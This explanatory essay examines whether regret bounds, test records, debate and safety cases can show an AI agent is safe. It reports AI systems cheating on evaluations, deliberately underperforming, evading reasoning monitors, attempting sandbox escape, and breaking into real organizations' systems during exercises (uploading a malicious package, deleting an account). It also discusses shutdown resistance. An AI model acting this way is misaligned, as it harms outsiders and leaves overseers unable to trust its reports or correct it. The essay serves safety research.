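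V* is the most that anyone who knew h* could guarantee per round. Suppose the server agent can send requests along two routes. Requests get answered 60 to 95 percent of the time on route A and 80 to 85 percent of the time on route B. The guaranteed values are 0.60 and 0.80, so V* is 0.80. The adversary can change the rates within these limits at any time, including in response to what the agent has done, so the theorem also covers an attacker who studies the agent.

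An agent can beat this standard and use the surplus to offset a harmful act, so dividing regret by the action gap no longer limits the number of such acts. If route B answers 85 percent of requests, an agent that uses it beats the standard by 0.05 points a step, or 50 points in 1,000 steps. More precise hypotheses reduce the problem, since the bound holds for every true hypothesis in the class. If the class also contains the hypothesis that route B always answers at least 84 percent, the standard rises to 0.84 and the surplus falls to 10 points.

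Traps weaken the guarantee further. If a ruined database can reduce every later reward to zero, a true hypothesis must allow a reward of zero for every action. Its guaranteed value is therefore zero, which every agent achieves. Appel and Kosoy also give a bound for multi-step tasks that allows for lasting damage within an episode, but the environment resets when the episode ends.

They compare the agent with the guaranteed value because the more usual comparison, with the best action in hindsight, can make regret exponential in the length of an episode. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their regret grows as

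$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

The best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power of T. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set H = 10, S = 100 and A = 10, the new bound rules out nothing for about the first billion episodes. Guaranteeing an average loss of 0.02 per episode, where the guaranteed value is at most 1, takes about 2.5 trillion episodes. The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems.

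### A robust learner that a computer can run

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a fast algorithm. An action is a list of numerical settings, an outcome is a list of measurements, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the two but leave some measurements undetermined. The learner keeps a region of combinations of settings and measurements that it treats as possible. The region starts small, so the learner's estimates are optimistic. The learner chooses the action with the best worst case inside the region, repeats it for n rounds and averages the outcomes.

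If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it, which happens only about log n times. If the average falls inside, the setting has performed about as well as the learner expected, apart from noise of about 1/√n per round. The total loss is therefore about n log n + T/√n, which grows as the two-thirds power of T with the best choice of n. A better version ends each block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which lowers the loss to about √T, the best possible rate. Over a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, this reduces the loss from 10,000 points to 1,000. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from the researchers' notes.

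In the slower version, if the learner's region contains no possible outcome for some setting, the learner tries that setting next, even if doing so would delete the backup on real servers.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, meaning no fast algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. The fast algorithm requires the possible outcomes to form a ball. If they instead form a simplex (the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list), even finding the best setting for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where planning with a known hypothesis is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

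Working software is at an even earlier stage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first proof of concept. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment where it had no basis for assigning some of the probabilities. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. But the agent handles only problems without a changing state, so it cannot represent someone deleting a backup that is needed a month later.

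### Simple worlds that take very long to learn

An environment with a short description can still be slow to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows this with a game in which the agent enters a password one bit at a time. The right password leads to a state that gives 1 point per step for as long as the agent stays there. A wrong password sends the agent back to the start, so there are no traps.

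With a 40-bit password, the game takes 40 bits and a few rules to describe, and a player who knows the password reaches the reward in 40 steps. An agent that has to guess needs about 550 billion attempts on average, or 22 trillion steps. At one step per second, this takes about 700,000 years, and a faster processor inside the agent does not help if the terminal accepts only one bit per second. We therefore can't expect a regret bound that depends only on the game's description length and the number of steps to the reward, and that also grows slowly with time.

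The comparison policy knows the password from the start, so the agent's regret is about 1 point for each of those steps, though it has done nothing harmful. A theorem that covers every environment with a short description must permit losses of this size, and a bound that loose can't rule out almost any harm. To have a small bound, a theorem must exclude password games or assume that the agent gets some other evidence. The owners should check which of these it does, since real servers have passwords.

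### From provable algorithms to deep networks

Theorists have fast algorithms with proven regret bounds for environments with few states, and for some larger ones with a convenient mathematical structure. But realistic descriptions have far too many states for the basic results. A hundred machines that can each be up or down have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states (S), or about 10³⁰. With ten actions (A) and episodes of ten steps (H), the standard regret bound of √(HSAT) rules out nothing until the number of steps (T) reaches about 10³². If traps are possible, it is NP-hard even to approximate the plan with the best average score over the agent's hypotheses, however few and simple those hypotheses are.

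Kosoy hopes to find a language for hypotheses that exploits the structure of the world, such as parts that barely interact, or slow processes made up of fast ones. The prior would favor hypotheses with short descriptions in this language, and the agent could plan and learn quickly with any of them. UK AISI lists this among its open questions because it wants proofs that apply to agents running on frontier-scale hardware, not only to theoretical models of them.

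Kosoy considers it plausible that deep networks such as transformers, which underlie current language models, already learn with the right prior. Finding the exact network that fits a set of data is NP-complete in general, yet training works well in practice, and nobody has fully explained why. A theorem about a different algorithm does not cover these networks, so someone would still have to prove a bound for the networks themselves.

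A claim that an algorithm is both fast and has sublinear regret can also mean very little. Kosoy and Pathak point out that even a very slow learner can meet both conditions if it postpones its expensive computation until enough rounds have passed. If the computation takes 2⁴⁰ operations, the algorithm can behave arbitrarily for about 2⁴⁰ rounds, by which point the computation averages one operation per round. They therefore require regret to be at most $T^{1-\alpha}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above zero.

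Kosoy expects a finished system to contain some heuristics without proofs, but only ones that cannot invalidate the assumptions of the risk analysis. If such a heuristic fails, the system becomes less capable but stays safe. A heuristic that speeds up the server agent's search for a good maintenance plan could meet this condition if the mentor check still applied to every command, but one that replaced the check with a network's prediction would not.

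### Effects outside the output channel

A theorem applies to a fixed list of actions, which for the server agent are the commands it submits through its interface. But the computer that runs the agent also shares memory with other programs and gives off heat and radio waves. A program that exploited a bug in the operating system, or switched memory cells in a pattern that sent a radio signal, would affect the world without taking any action on the list. The bound does not cover such effects, which Kosoy treats as a separate problem.

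The world can also change the agent. The learner in the theorem always follows the same algorithm, but if the server agent runs on one of the machines it maintains, a bad update can overwrite its program. Kosoy suggests treating such an overwrite as a trap with a reward equal to the expected value of what happens afterwards. As with other traps, the agent would need a mentor or some other source of prior knowledge to avoid it.

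To block unintended outputs, Kosoy proposes running the whole agent under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Only someone with the key, which would be kept far from the machine, could turn the results into usable commands. The protection would hold if even a quantum computer cannot break the encryption and if the program cannot use physical processes that compute more powerfully than a quantum computer.

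The disadvantage is an enormous slowdown, which Kosoy worries would leave a safe system unable to compete with unsafe ones unless its builders had a great deal of spare computing power or a national budget. The alternative is to model the software, the hardware and their immediate surroundings in detail and prove that the agent cannot alter its own program from within. The proof would also have to show that unintended channels carry very little information. Kosoy thinks eliminating this leak is probably physically impossible, so someone would still have to show that a small leak is not enough to do harm. In 2018 Kosoy did not know what that argument would look like.

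### Whether inner goals can defeat the proof

If all these assumptions hold and blocking the stop command loses a lot of score, a small enough regret bound makes blocking rare, whatever goals the agent has. Byrnes, who found this argument "too easy", cannot point to a flaw in it, but doubts that anyone can prove the bound for a learner capable enough to be dangerous.

Such a learner may contain a process with goals of its own. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people want other things and use contraceptives. Byrnes thinks a capable learner needs such a process. To invent useful concepts, it has to decide which ideas to pursue and learn which kinds of thinking work, much as a player learns to win a video game. A system that wants to understand a subject better has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Byrnes accepts that a learner which only adjusts the probabilities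 on a list of hypotheses may have no inner goals, but expects it to remain far below human ability.

Suppose inner goals sometimes lower a learner's score, and only a particular design feature prevents that. A regret bound is then false for learners without the feature, so any correct proof must use that feature. Published regret proofs look like ordinary statistics and contain nothing about inner goals. Byrnes therefore predicts that for goal-seeking learners, regret proofs will either fail or include a long discussion of inner goals.

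Kosoy replies that regret bounds already deal with one version of the problem, in which the AI simulates other agents while reasoning. Suppose the server agent considers the hypothesis that a distant superintelligence is simulating the company's servers. Under this hypothesis, the simulation matches reality until a certain moment, then rewards the agent if the agent has deleted the backup. An agent that gave this hypothesis enough weight would delete the backup. But under delegative reinforcement learning, the agent notices that its hypotheses differ on whether an operator would ever delete the backup, so it leaves the decision to the operator. The operator does not delete the backup, and the agent lowers the probability it assigns to the simulation hypothesis.

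Kosoy concedes that this can fail if the prior overwhelmingly favors the malign simulation hypothesis. In the earlier example with a 4 percent trap risk, the agent discarded every hypothesis with a probability below 0.0022. If the simulation hypothesis starts with 999 times the weight of the true hypothesis, the true one starts at 0.001 and the agent discards it almost immediately. The theorem behind that example assumes that all hypotheses start equally likely, which excludes this case.

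Kosoy also claims more broadly that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. This would include deep reinforcement learning, for which theorists have yet to identify the prior and the rate. The claim depends heavily on the word "natural", because any policy has zero regret under some prior. For example, an agent that always blocks its stop command is optimal if the prior contains only worlds where blocking is best. Even with a natural prior, the bound guarantees little in the owners' world if the prior gives that world a tiny weight.

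To settle the matter in Kosoy's favor, someone would have to prove a bound for a learner that can invent new concepts and is practical to run. The theorem would need an explicit rate, a prior that gives enough weight to worlds like ours, and a way to handle traps. Byrnes's position would need an argument that every learner that can invent concepts searches in a goal-directed way, and that no proof can bound the resulting losses without examining the learner's goals. Neither result exists. Kosoy and Pathak's fast learner does not decide the question because it solves a fixed optimization problem and is very far from inventing concepts.

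The dispute over a particular proof is often about a step that the theorem assumes is computed exactly. Delegative reinforcement learning, for instance, assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any hypothesis. If engineers use a trained network for that step, they need a bound on the network's errors. Goals inside the network are one possible source of those errors.

### What low regret proves about an agent's knowledge

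A regret bound can establish what an agent must know, although it doesn't determine the agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does well on enough different goals has learned how its environment works. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. The goal's depth n is the number of steps in the longest such sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal with at least 1−δ times the best possible probability.

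The proof extracts the agent's knowledge by giving it choices. Suppose we want to know the probability p that a restart repairs a stalled machine. We tell the agent to do one of two things: take action a first and then see at most k repairs in 100 restarts, or take action b first and then see more than k. The agent's first action shows which result it treats as more likely. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent switches from b to a when k is about 30. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment, and the error in each probability is at most

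$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table applies this formula to the restart and to a database that fails in one of every 10,000 steps.

| Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest error, p = 0.3 | Largest error, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.0014 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.00045 |
| 1,001 | 0.90 | 0.065 | 0.0014 |
| 10,001 | 0.02 | 0.0065 | 0.00014 |

An agent that can handle long goals must know a good deal about common events, even if it falls 90 percent short of the best possible success rate, but it may know nothing about rare ones. Even at a depth of 10,001, the possible error in the agent's estimate of the chance that the database fails is larger than the chance itself. The theorem therefore allows a very competent agent to act as if the database never fails, and such an agent has no reason to keep the backup. The theorem also assumes that the agent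 can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound did not apply to them. The average error in the extracted model still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can recover anything about the environment's transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only at goals one step ahead.

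The original theorem covers agents that never act at random and always see the full state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that can act at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could choose between the two options by coin toss and reveal nothing. With p = 0.3, a depth of 1,001 and a failure rate of 0.02, the largest error rises from 0.021 to about 0.027. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that do not randomize, and that the error then shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work for decisions under uncertainty.

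Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for agents that cannot see the full state is strange. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. After its first choice, the agent can achieve the goal by acting at random, without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

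None of these theorems can identify an agent's own goal, because the procedure takes the goal as an input. Planning uses a model of the world and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues use the policy and the goals to infer the model. An agent that can protect or delete the backup as instructed shows what it knows about backups, but not what it would do without instructions. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses its knowledge to plan.

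An extracted model could still help the owners check an agent's plans. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the procedure that recovers an agent's beliefs, true or false, if the agent acts almost optimally according to them. The owners might discover, for example, that the agent wrongly thinks there is a second backup. This works only if the agent pursues each test goal as well as it can, and an agent that underperforms on purpose could give them a false model.

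## High measured scores without a proof

Companies release frontier language models without a regret bound. Buyers instead get a system card, the developer's report of the model's test results. If the servers' owners want to use such a model as their agent, they have to work out how much those results rule out.

### How much a clean test record excludes

Suppose the owners run 3,000 independent tests and the agent never does anything harmful. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing every test is (1−p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.1 percent. The owners can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. In general, n clean tests give an upper limit of about 3/n at that confidence level. A rate of 0.1 percent still allows 10,000 failures in ten million uses, and lowering that to one failure would take about 30 million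 clean tests.

For modest targets, testing is much easier than proof. To keep the chance of deleting the only backup within 1,000 steps below 1 percent, the owners needed a normalized regret of about 0.0003. About 300 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, with no deletion in any of them, would support the same limit with 95 percent confidence, and the owners would not have to estimate an action gap.

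The calculation fails if the tests are not independent. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios repeated 100 times, and the agent either always or never fails in a given scenario, they count as only 30 tests and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. The same limit applies to any situation that comes up in only 30 of the tests, such as a full disk on a machine with a single backup. If the reviewers spot only half of the failures, the limit from 3,000 clean tests doubles to 0.2 percent.

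OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a clean record on one version of a task did not carry over to another. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on its falsification rate for that version at 0.015 percent. In 10,000 runs of the baseline version, it falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17 percent, more than ten times that limit.

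Apollo does not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning included references to being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. OpenAI has separately reported that models' awareness of being tested has influenced alignment evaluation results.

Replaying real work is one way to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding sessions and had Astra carry out the last turn of each, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking and disabling monitoring systems. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 cases were flagged. Astra's rate was 0.063 percent, which would be about 6,300 flags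 in ten million such tasks.

The replays were fairly realistic. When a judge model tried to pick the genuine recording from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of replays, compared with 0.76 percent of the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI also warns that its staff's work differs from that of outside customers.

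### Scores that come from cheating

A high score is even weaker evidence if the model earned it by specification gaming, which means doing well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not want. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating made the score almost meaningless. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The score is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

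METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's score is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but it did not publish a cheating rate.

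METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the rate of detected cheating is therefore not enough to tell whether a model cheats less or hides it better.

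*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes cheating easy to detect by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which means a model's pass rate is its cheating rate. Frontier models often cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. A regret bound on the test score would make the cheating worse, since honest work scores zero and any agent close to the best possible score has to cheat. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real tasks are impossible, which the benchmark cannot measure.

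### Models that broke into real systems

An impossible or misconfigured task can also lead a model to harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment. All four happened in exercises where the model had to find a secret string, the "flag", on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

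Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

The score in such an exercise depends only on capturing the flag. Breaking into an outsider's system doesn't lower that score, and when the intended route fails, it may look like the only way left to score. Even a proven bound on regret in that score would not have ruled out any of the four incidents.

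Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased toward finishing the task. For example, one internal research model treated 31 percent of the evidence it found as signs that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged 66 percent of it to be signs of a real internet.

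To see what drove the behavior, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the recordings, with and without changes to the evidence. With the evidence unchanged, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69 percent of reruns. This fell to 23 percent when a notice on the company's system said access was not permitted, and to zero when a message from the operator forbade access. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous.

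Pre-release tests had not predicted any of this. None included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic has since built such tests. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in a simulated flag exercise, tried to escape its restricted environment in a coding task, or attacked a simulated copy of the AI platform Hugging Face.

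| Model | Flag exercise (%) | Escape attempt (%) | Hugging Face attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Good behavior on one of these tests is weak evidence of good behavior on another. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated platform, although it had already attacked real systems, and Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape but did severe harm in a third of the flag exercises. The rates are not forecasts of ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and in the flag exercise the models did severe harm only when they thought, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

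The cause of the differences in escape attempts is uncertain, but Anthropic suspects it is mainly training that accidentally rewards cheating. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs.

Tests also misled Anthropic when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on impossible tasks and rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now thinks leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake.

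Monitoring may not make up for gaps in testing. In the PyPI incident, an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, it flagged about half.

The problem extends beyond Claude. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by UK AISI. UK AISI later ran simulated exercises on Astra, and OpenAI reports the results. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs when they explicitly ruled out using it.

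### Retraining before the damage adds up

If no test can cover every situation, a developer can keep training the model on the situations that arise. In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) argues that this is enough when no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. The model may behave badly when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

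Christiano's argument breaks the total loss into single decisions, much as regret breaks into action gaps. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of giving output y at step t and behaving as an aligned model would ever after. The loss at that step is the difference between $U_t$ for the aligned model's output and $U_t$ for the actual one, and these losses add up to the total. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can lose, and k the number of steps before the developer can retrain on new data. The goal is a total loss over T decisions of order

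$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose an aligned server agent would earn 1 point per decision, a bad decision loses at most 1 point, and retraining takes 10 decisions. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, the permitted loss is 10,000 points, or 1 percent of what the aligned agent would earn. If deleting the last backup can lose 100,000 points, the permitted loss rises to a billion points, a thousand times what the agent could earn. The argument therefore covers slow or badly planned updates but not deleting the last backup.

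Christiano does not claim to have proved the bound for neural networks. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model in small steps that reduce its errors. This method has a regret bound of this form when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that the function has a single valley and every downhill step leads toward the bottom. A neural network's loss function has many valleys. Christiano replies that if training can't find the best model, the same difficulty affects unaligned models, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This argument is heuristic, and it works only if an aligned model is about as easy to find as an unaligned one.

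The bound also assumes that the developer can calculate $U_t$, so someone still has to find a good objective. Christiano points out that a bad objective can be unsafe even when the stakes are low, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand, even if no single change does much harm.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to supply the missing objective. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the operators reset the data center.

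During training, two AI systems debate an answer and a human judge decides who wins. Training rewards the winner, so a system should learn to be honest if a capable opponent can expose its lies. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
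- At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

This argument also infers safety from competence, with debaters rewarded for winning. Whether the honest debater wins depends partly on the judges, because training would teach the debaters to exploit any systematic human bias. It also depends on whether debaters can find each other's mistakes. A dishonest debater might win with an argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw in a practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues hope that a new form of debate avoids this problem, provided that small changes in the probabilities of individual subclaims do not change the final answer. Existing experiments give limited support. Debate has helped judges who had less information than the debaters, but it has not shown the same benefit when that difference is small or absent.

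Debate errors add a second term to the permitted loss, which becomes of order

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

With the same numbers as before and ε′ = 0.01, each term allows a loss of 10,000 points over a million decisions. Over 100 million decisions, the first term allows a loss of 100,000 points and the second allows a million. Retraining reduces only the first term's loss per decision, so the agent can keep losing 0.01 points per decision forever. An error in a proxy reward limits what further learning can achieve in much the same way.

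The sketch's argument for tolerating these errors is that effective sabotage takes many bad actions in one run. Suppose it takes 10, a run has 1,000 actions, and the error rate is 0.1 percent. If the errors are independent, about one run in 9 million contains 10 of them. But the average error rate would be the same if 10 percent of runs contained 10 errors each and the rest contained none. Buhl and colleagues assume that a model may choose its errors to do the most damage, so the developer needs to limit errors within a single run as well as on average. Resetting the data center is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs.

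The case fails if one bad action is enough, as with the last backup, so Buhl and colleagues restrict it to low-stakes settings. They do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques of 2025. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to alignment safety cases. Older safety-critical industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to present one after development, as a justification. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most because it specifies the deployment setting and includes continued training during use.

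### Deliberate underperformance in training

The largest gap in the sketch is the claim that training reaches nearly the best possible play. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards for its own attempts, so training can't reinforce a good strategy that the model never tries. Researchers use the term "exploration hacking" for a model deliberately limiting what it tries in order to influence how training changes it.

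Suppose a debater knows an argument that would expose its opponent's false claim, but uses it only once in a million attempts. There is about a 90 percent chance that the argument never appears in 100,000 training debates. The reward levels off and training looks complete. Bandit algorithms with proven regret bounds avoid this because their rules force them to keep trying neglected options, whereas what a language model tries depends largely on its own behavior.

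UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* notes that this could allow harm even if every policy with the best possible reward is safe, because the model would not be one of those policies. In the debate sketch, the judges would reward honesty correctly, but false conclusions would stand because the debaters would withhold certain counterarguments. Continued training during use would not help, because the model could withhold the same arguments then too.

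In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can resist training in this way. They taught Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to write faulty code when a task contained signs of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65 percent of test cases on tasks without those signs and about 20 percent on tasks with them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct code. This restored the hidden ability in a version with a weak habit of underperforming, but in a version with a strong habit, performance stayed flat on tasks with the signs and high on the others.

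The same model was easy to detect and fix. Another AI system could distinguish its code from that of models that really were less able, and about 100 steps of training on correct examples from a smaller model restored its performance. Such examples work because the model no longer has to find the right answer itself. Training was also harder to resist on tasks with partial credit, because attempts then earn different rewards and training can reinforce the better ones.

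In August 2026, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reported a similar recovery. Reinforcement learning had taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to fail when it recognized an evaluation, lowering its accuracy from 85 to 4 percent. An intervention on selected circuits recovered about 99 percent of the lost accuracy.

It is less clear that these remedies would work on the strongest models. The models in Jang and colleagues' study openly discussed their underperformance in their reasoning, which made them easy to catch. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about form or wording 61 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for Sol.

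In all these experiments, researchers trained or told the model to underperform. To test whether models underperform unprompted, Jang and colleagues let 12 frontier models find files about their own training during a virology test. An AI judge classified 18 percent of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23 percent when they contained the most. Exploration hacking was rare when the models instead got minimal information about their training from the prompt. Many models reasoned about the training but did not act on it. Occasional underperformance also achieves little, because training can reinforce the attempts in which the model does its best.

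The debate safety case needs evidence that a model is not passing up much reward, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. One of their ideas is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and keep the best. If that attempt scores 0.9 and the trained model has leveled off at 0.7, the trained model is missing at least 0.2. But if both score 0.7, the trained model might still be capable of 0.95. The comparison therefore gives a lower limit on regret, the amount of reward the model misses, but the safety case needs an upper limit. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to obtain one and expected it to require new techniques for examining a model's internals.

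## Proving safety separately from performance

A developer who cannot put an upper limit on a model's regret cannot use regret to show that the model is safe. Even a proven limit rules out little when a harmful act loses the agent almost no score, or when nobody can estimate the loss. Some theorists therefore prove a separate theorem about harm, which can hold even if the agent performs badly.

### A criterion for agents that don't know enough

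Kosoy, whose research programme ties safety closely to regret, also sees a need for a second criterion. A regret bound that assumes realizability guarantees nothing once the users' beliefs are too complex for the agent to model. Kosoy worries about an agent that can cause a catastrophe but isn't powerful enough to know that it shouldn't.

Under the second criterion, the agent must avoid catastrophic damage in every world that meets a few basic assumptions, such as that people acting without the agent are fairly safe. It does not have to score well in all of them, which would be impossible. To measure the damage, Kosoy compares two courses of events. In the first, people carry on without the agent until some event S. In the second, the agent acts until S. In both, the policy that is best according to the users' own beliefs then takes over. The agent's "dangerousness" is the expected score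 of the first minus that of the second.

The switch at S makes it possible to detect damage that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose the server agent deletes years of performance records that the operators never look at. The servers run as well as before, so a plain comparison with the operators shows no loss. But if a better agent arrives next year and could have used the records to raise the score from 90 to 95, the deletion has a dangerousness of 5 points. The criterion has to hold for every choice of S.

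The criterion also limits shutdown resistance. If people would comply with a stop command and believe that stopping is right, an agent that does something irreversible to prevent shutdown has high dangerousness. The criterion permits brief resistance, such as stalling harmlessly for a few minutes, because this does not give the agent high dangerousness.

Kosoy thinks an agent could meet the criterion by asking its users questions. If it correctly predicts the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, it can be 95 percent confident that it would get at most about 1 percent of such questions wrong, even if its prior is bad. It could then take only actions that these answers show to be safe, and otherwise do what people would have done. But Kosoy also cautions that a user may change an answer after hearing a good rebuttal, and that no number of questions can prove that no such rebuttal exists.

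### Not raising the user's risk

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a related rule, the Hippocratic principle: an AI should not make things worse than they would be if the users handled the task themselves, judged by the users' own beliefs. Let $U_h(v)$ be the expected value of the outcome in a possible world v if the human does the task, and $U_a(v)$ the expected value if the AI helps. The rule requires

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\max(U_h(v)-U_a(v),\,0)\big]\le\epsilon$$

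for a small ε, whatever event ends the task. The maximum prevents gains in one world from making up for losses in another. If the AI gains 10 points in one world and loses 10 in another equally likely one, its average effect is zero, but the left side is 5.

An AI can satisfy the rule trivially by leaving every decision to the human. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor devised for agents whose stated goal leaves out something people care about, is a way to do better. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base policy, such as the way an operator normally works. It ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies those actions have under the base policy.

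If q is one fifth, no action becomes more than five times as likely as it was under the base policy. If a human operator has a 1 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake, the agent that replaces them has at most a 5 percent chance. This limit holds even if the mistake wrongly gets the highest score, and the designers don't need to know which action is the mistake. Drawing five actions from the base policy and taking the best gives almost the same result, since the chance that the mistake is among the five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent.

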